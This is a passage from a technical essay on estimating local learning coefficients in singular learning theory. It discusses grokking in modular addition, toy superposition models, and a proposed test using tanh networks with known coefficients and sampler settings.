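Their main experiment uses p = 53 and H = 1,024. They bound the first coefficient between 2,782.5 and 27,136. Squared sums of the two inputs' weights can span every function on the 53 × 53 addition table, so l = 2,809 and the coefficient equals the upper bound. The second formula gives 80,896.

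These values conflict with the paper's account of grokking as a move from a higher coefficient to a lower one, but the two formulas aren't comparable. The first holds the hidden weights fixed, while the second lets all the weights vary. The second value is also too high for this task. The table has 2,809 pairs with 53 outputs each, so small changes to the weights can alter at most 148,877 numbers independently, and the coefficient can be at most half that, about 74,400. The formula assumes that any two different quadratic functions differ on at least one of the inputs, which isn't true in modular addition. Cullen and colleagues call the second value a generic reference value and say that the true coefficient may be lower.

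The two solutions compute different functions on the whole table. The networks trained on 40% of the pairs, about 1,124. Both solutions fit those pairs, but the memorising one does badly on the other 1,685.

One could treat the training pairs as the entire data distribution, which would make the two solutions almost functionally equivalent. This fits the measurements, because Cullen and colleagues computed their estimates from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated local learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new pairs improved, with almost no change in training accuracy. This may be the closest published result to one function having two local learning coefficients.

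However, this is weak evidence. The training loss was close to zero but not constant during the run. The training also penalised large weights, and if they shrank, a fixed pull could have changed the estimate, as it does for the rescaled ReLU unit. The sampler's settings are also a problem. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 27,136 would require an average excess loss of about 900 per example, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a loss of about one half.

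The absolute values of the estimates therefore can't be compared with the formulas, and Cullen and colleagues interpret them only up to an unknown scale. When they varied γ and the step size for a single trained network, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. With fixed settings, the final estimate grew in proportion to p and H, as the second formula predicts.

Other experiments compare networks whose functions clearly differ. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. In one arrangement, five features form a regular pentagon and the sixth has a silent ReLU unit, which leaves two weights and a bias free to vary. This arrangement has a local learning coefficient of 7. When the sixth feature joins the others in a hexagon,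 all three parameters are constrained and the coefficient rises to 8.5. The loss also falls from 0.069 to 0.048, so the two arrangements compute different functions.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found that the estimated local learning coefficient fell when a transformer's two attention heads went from handling overlapping ranges of numbers to dividing the range between them. This happened even without a penalty on large weights. The loss on new lists also fell during this stage, so here too the network's function was changing.

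### A test with known answers

A direct test would estimate the local learning coefficient before and after an edit that leaves the network's function unchanged, such as adding a dead unit or splitting a unit in two. A non-exhaustive search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment.

*From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers for estimating local learning coefficients on deep linear networks with between 100,000 and 100 million weights, including specially built parameters with known coefficients. It scores the samplers partly by their order preservation rate, the share of pairs with different true coefficients whose estimates are in the right order. For the larger networks, samplers that adapt the step size to each weight preserved the order over a wider range of settings.

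The earlier two-unit tanh network without biases would be a good place to start, because several of its parameters compute tanh(x) and have known coefficients. The parameter with duplicate units, (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), has λ = 5/4, and the one with a dead unit, (1, 1, 0, 2), has λ = 3/2. Both have multiplicity 1, so the logarithmic correction doesn't complicate the comparison. Copies made by exchanging units or flipping signs would serve as controls, because these operations preserve Euclidean distance and so shouldn't change the estimate beyond sampling noise.

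The sample size has to be large. Suppose that the inputs are spread uniformly between −3 and 3 and the noise has variance 1. Moving the duplicates' incoming weights apart by δ then raises the loss by only about 0.0002 δ⁴, once the other weights have adjusted. With γ = 10, expanding the loss around each parameter gives these rough predictions for a perfect sampler:

| Data points n | Duplicates, λ = 5/4 | Dead unit, λ = 3/2 |
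|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 10⁶ | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| 10⁸ | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With 10,000 data points, the estimates are in the right order but far too low, because in some directions the pull limits the draws more than the loss does. With a single input, an experimenter can compute the expected loss directly and set nβ to any value, so they wouldn't need to generate 10⁸ data points.

The strength of the pull, γ, matters as much as the sample size. If γ is 1,000, each weight typically moves by only about 0.03, which is too little for the δ⁴ term to matter. The duplicates would then score about 1.0 even at n = 10⁸.

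A weak pull causes the opposite problem, because a Gaussian gives every parameter some probability, including the duplicates at a distance of 1 from the dead unit. With γ fixed and unlimited data, a perfect sampler would eventually draw mostly from near the duplicates, and the estimate would be 5/4 at both starting points. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their estimator recovers λ(w) under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave for future work. This example suggests that γ has to increase with n, but slowly enough that the fourth-order term still affects the draws.

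An experimenter should therefore repeat the comparison over a grid of sample sizes and pull strengths, and look for a region where both estimates are stable. The difference would be easier to detect with more spare units. With ten, λ is 2.6 if they all copy the true unit, but 6 if they are dead and have different nonzero incoming weights.

### Near a degenerate point

A trained network usually ends up near one of these parameters rather than exactly on it, because noise in the data shifts the best fit slightly and training stops after a finite number of steps. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues describe two neurons in a ReLU network as approximately synchronized if their activations differ meaningfully on only a few data points.

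The estimate then depends on whether the sampler's draws move further than this offset. By the estimator's formula, the draws have an average excess loss of λ̂ log n/n. A well-trained network typically has an excess loss of order 1/n from fitting the noise in n data points, which is smaller by a factor of about log n. For duplicates with a million data points, the draws have an average excess loss of about 0.000017, compared with roughly 0.000001 for the offset. The sampler therefore explores the region around the degenerate point almost as if it had started there.

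The experiments on deep linear networks support this. Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient accurately both at the parameters that generated the data and at parameters found by 50,000 steps of training. But if training stops too early, the sampler may find parameters with lower loss than the trained ones, and the estimate can be negative. Lau and colleagues had to remove a few such runs from the ResNet18 results by hand.

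Many researchers fix nβ instead of letting it grow with the data. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses nβ = 30, as Cullen and colleagues do. The draws then have an average excess loss of λ̂/30, which is a much coarser tolerance. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that the estimator has lacked a reference for how far its draws may move the parameters of very large language models.

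The choice of tolerance can reverse the ranking of two parameters by estimated coefficient. Suppose a network has two tanh units with outgoing weights of 0.5 and incoming weights of 1 and 1.05. This parameter is irreducible, so its exact coefficient is 2, higher than the 3/2 of a network with a dead unit. If the tolerance is too coarse to detect the gap of 0.05 but fine enough to resolve the other directions, the units behave like duplicates and the estimate is close to 5/4, below 3/2.
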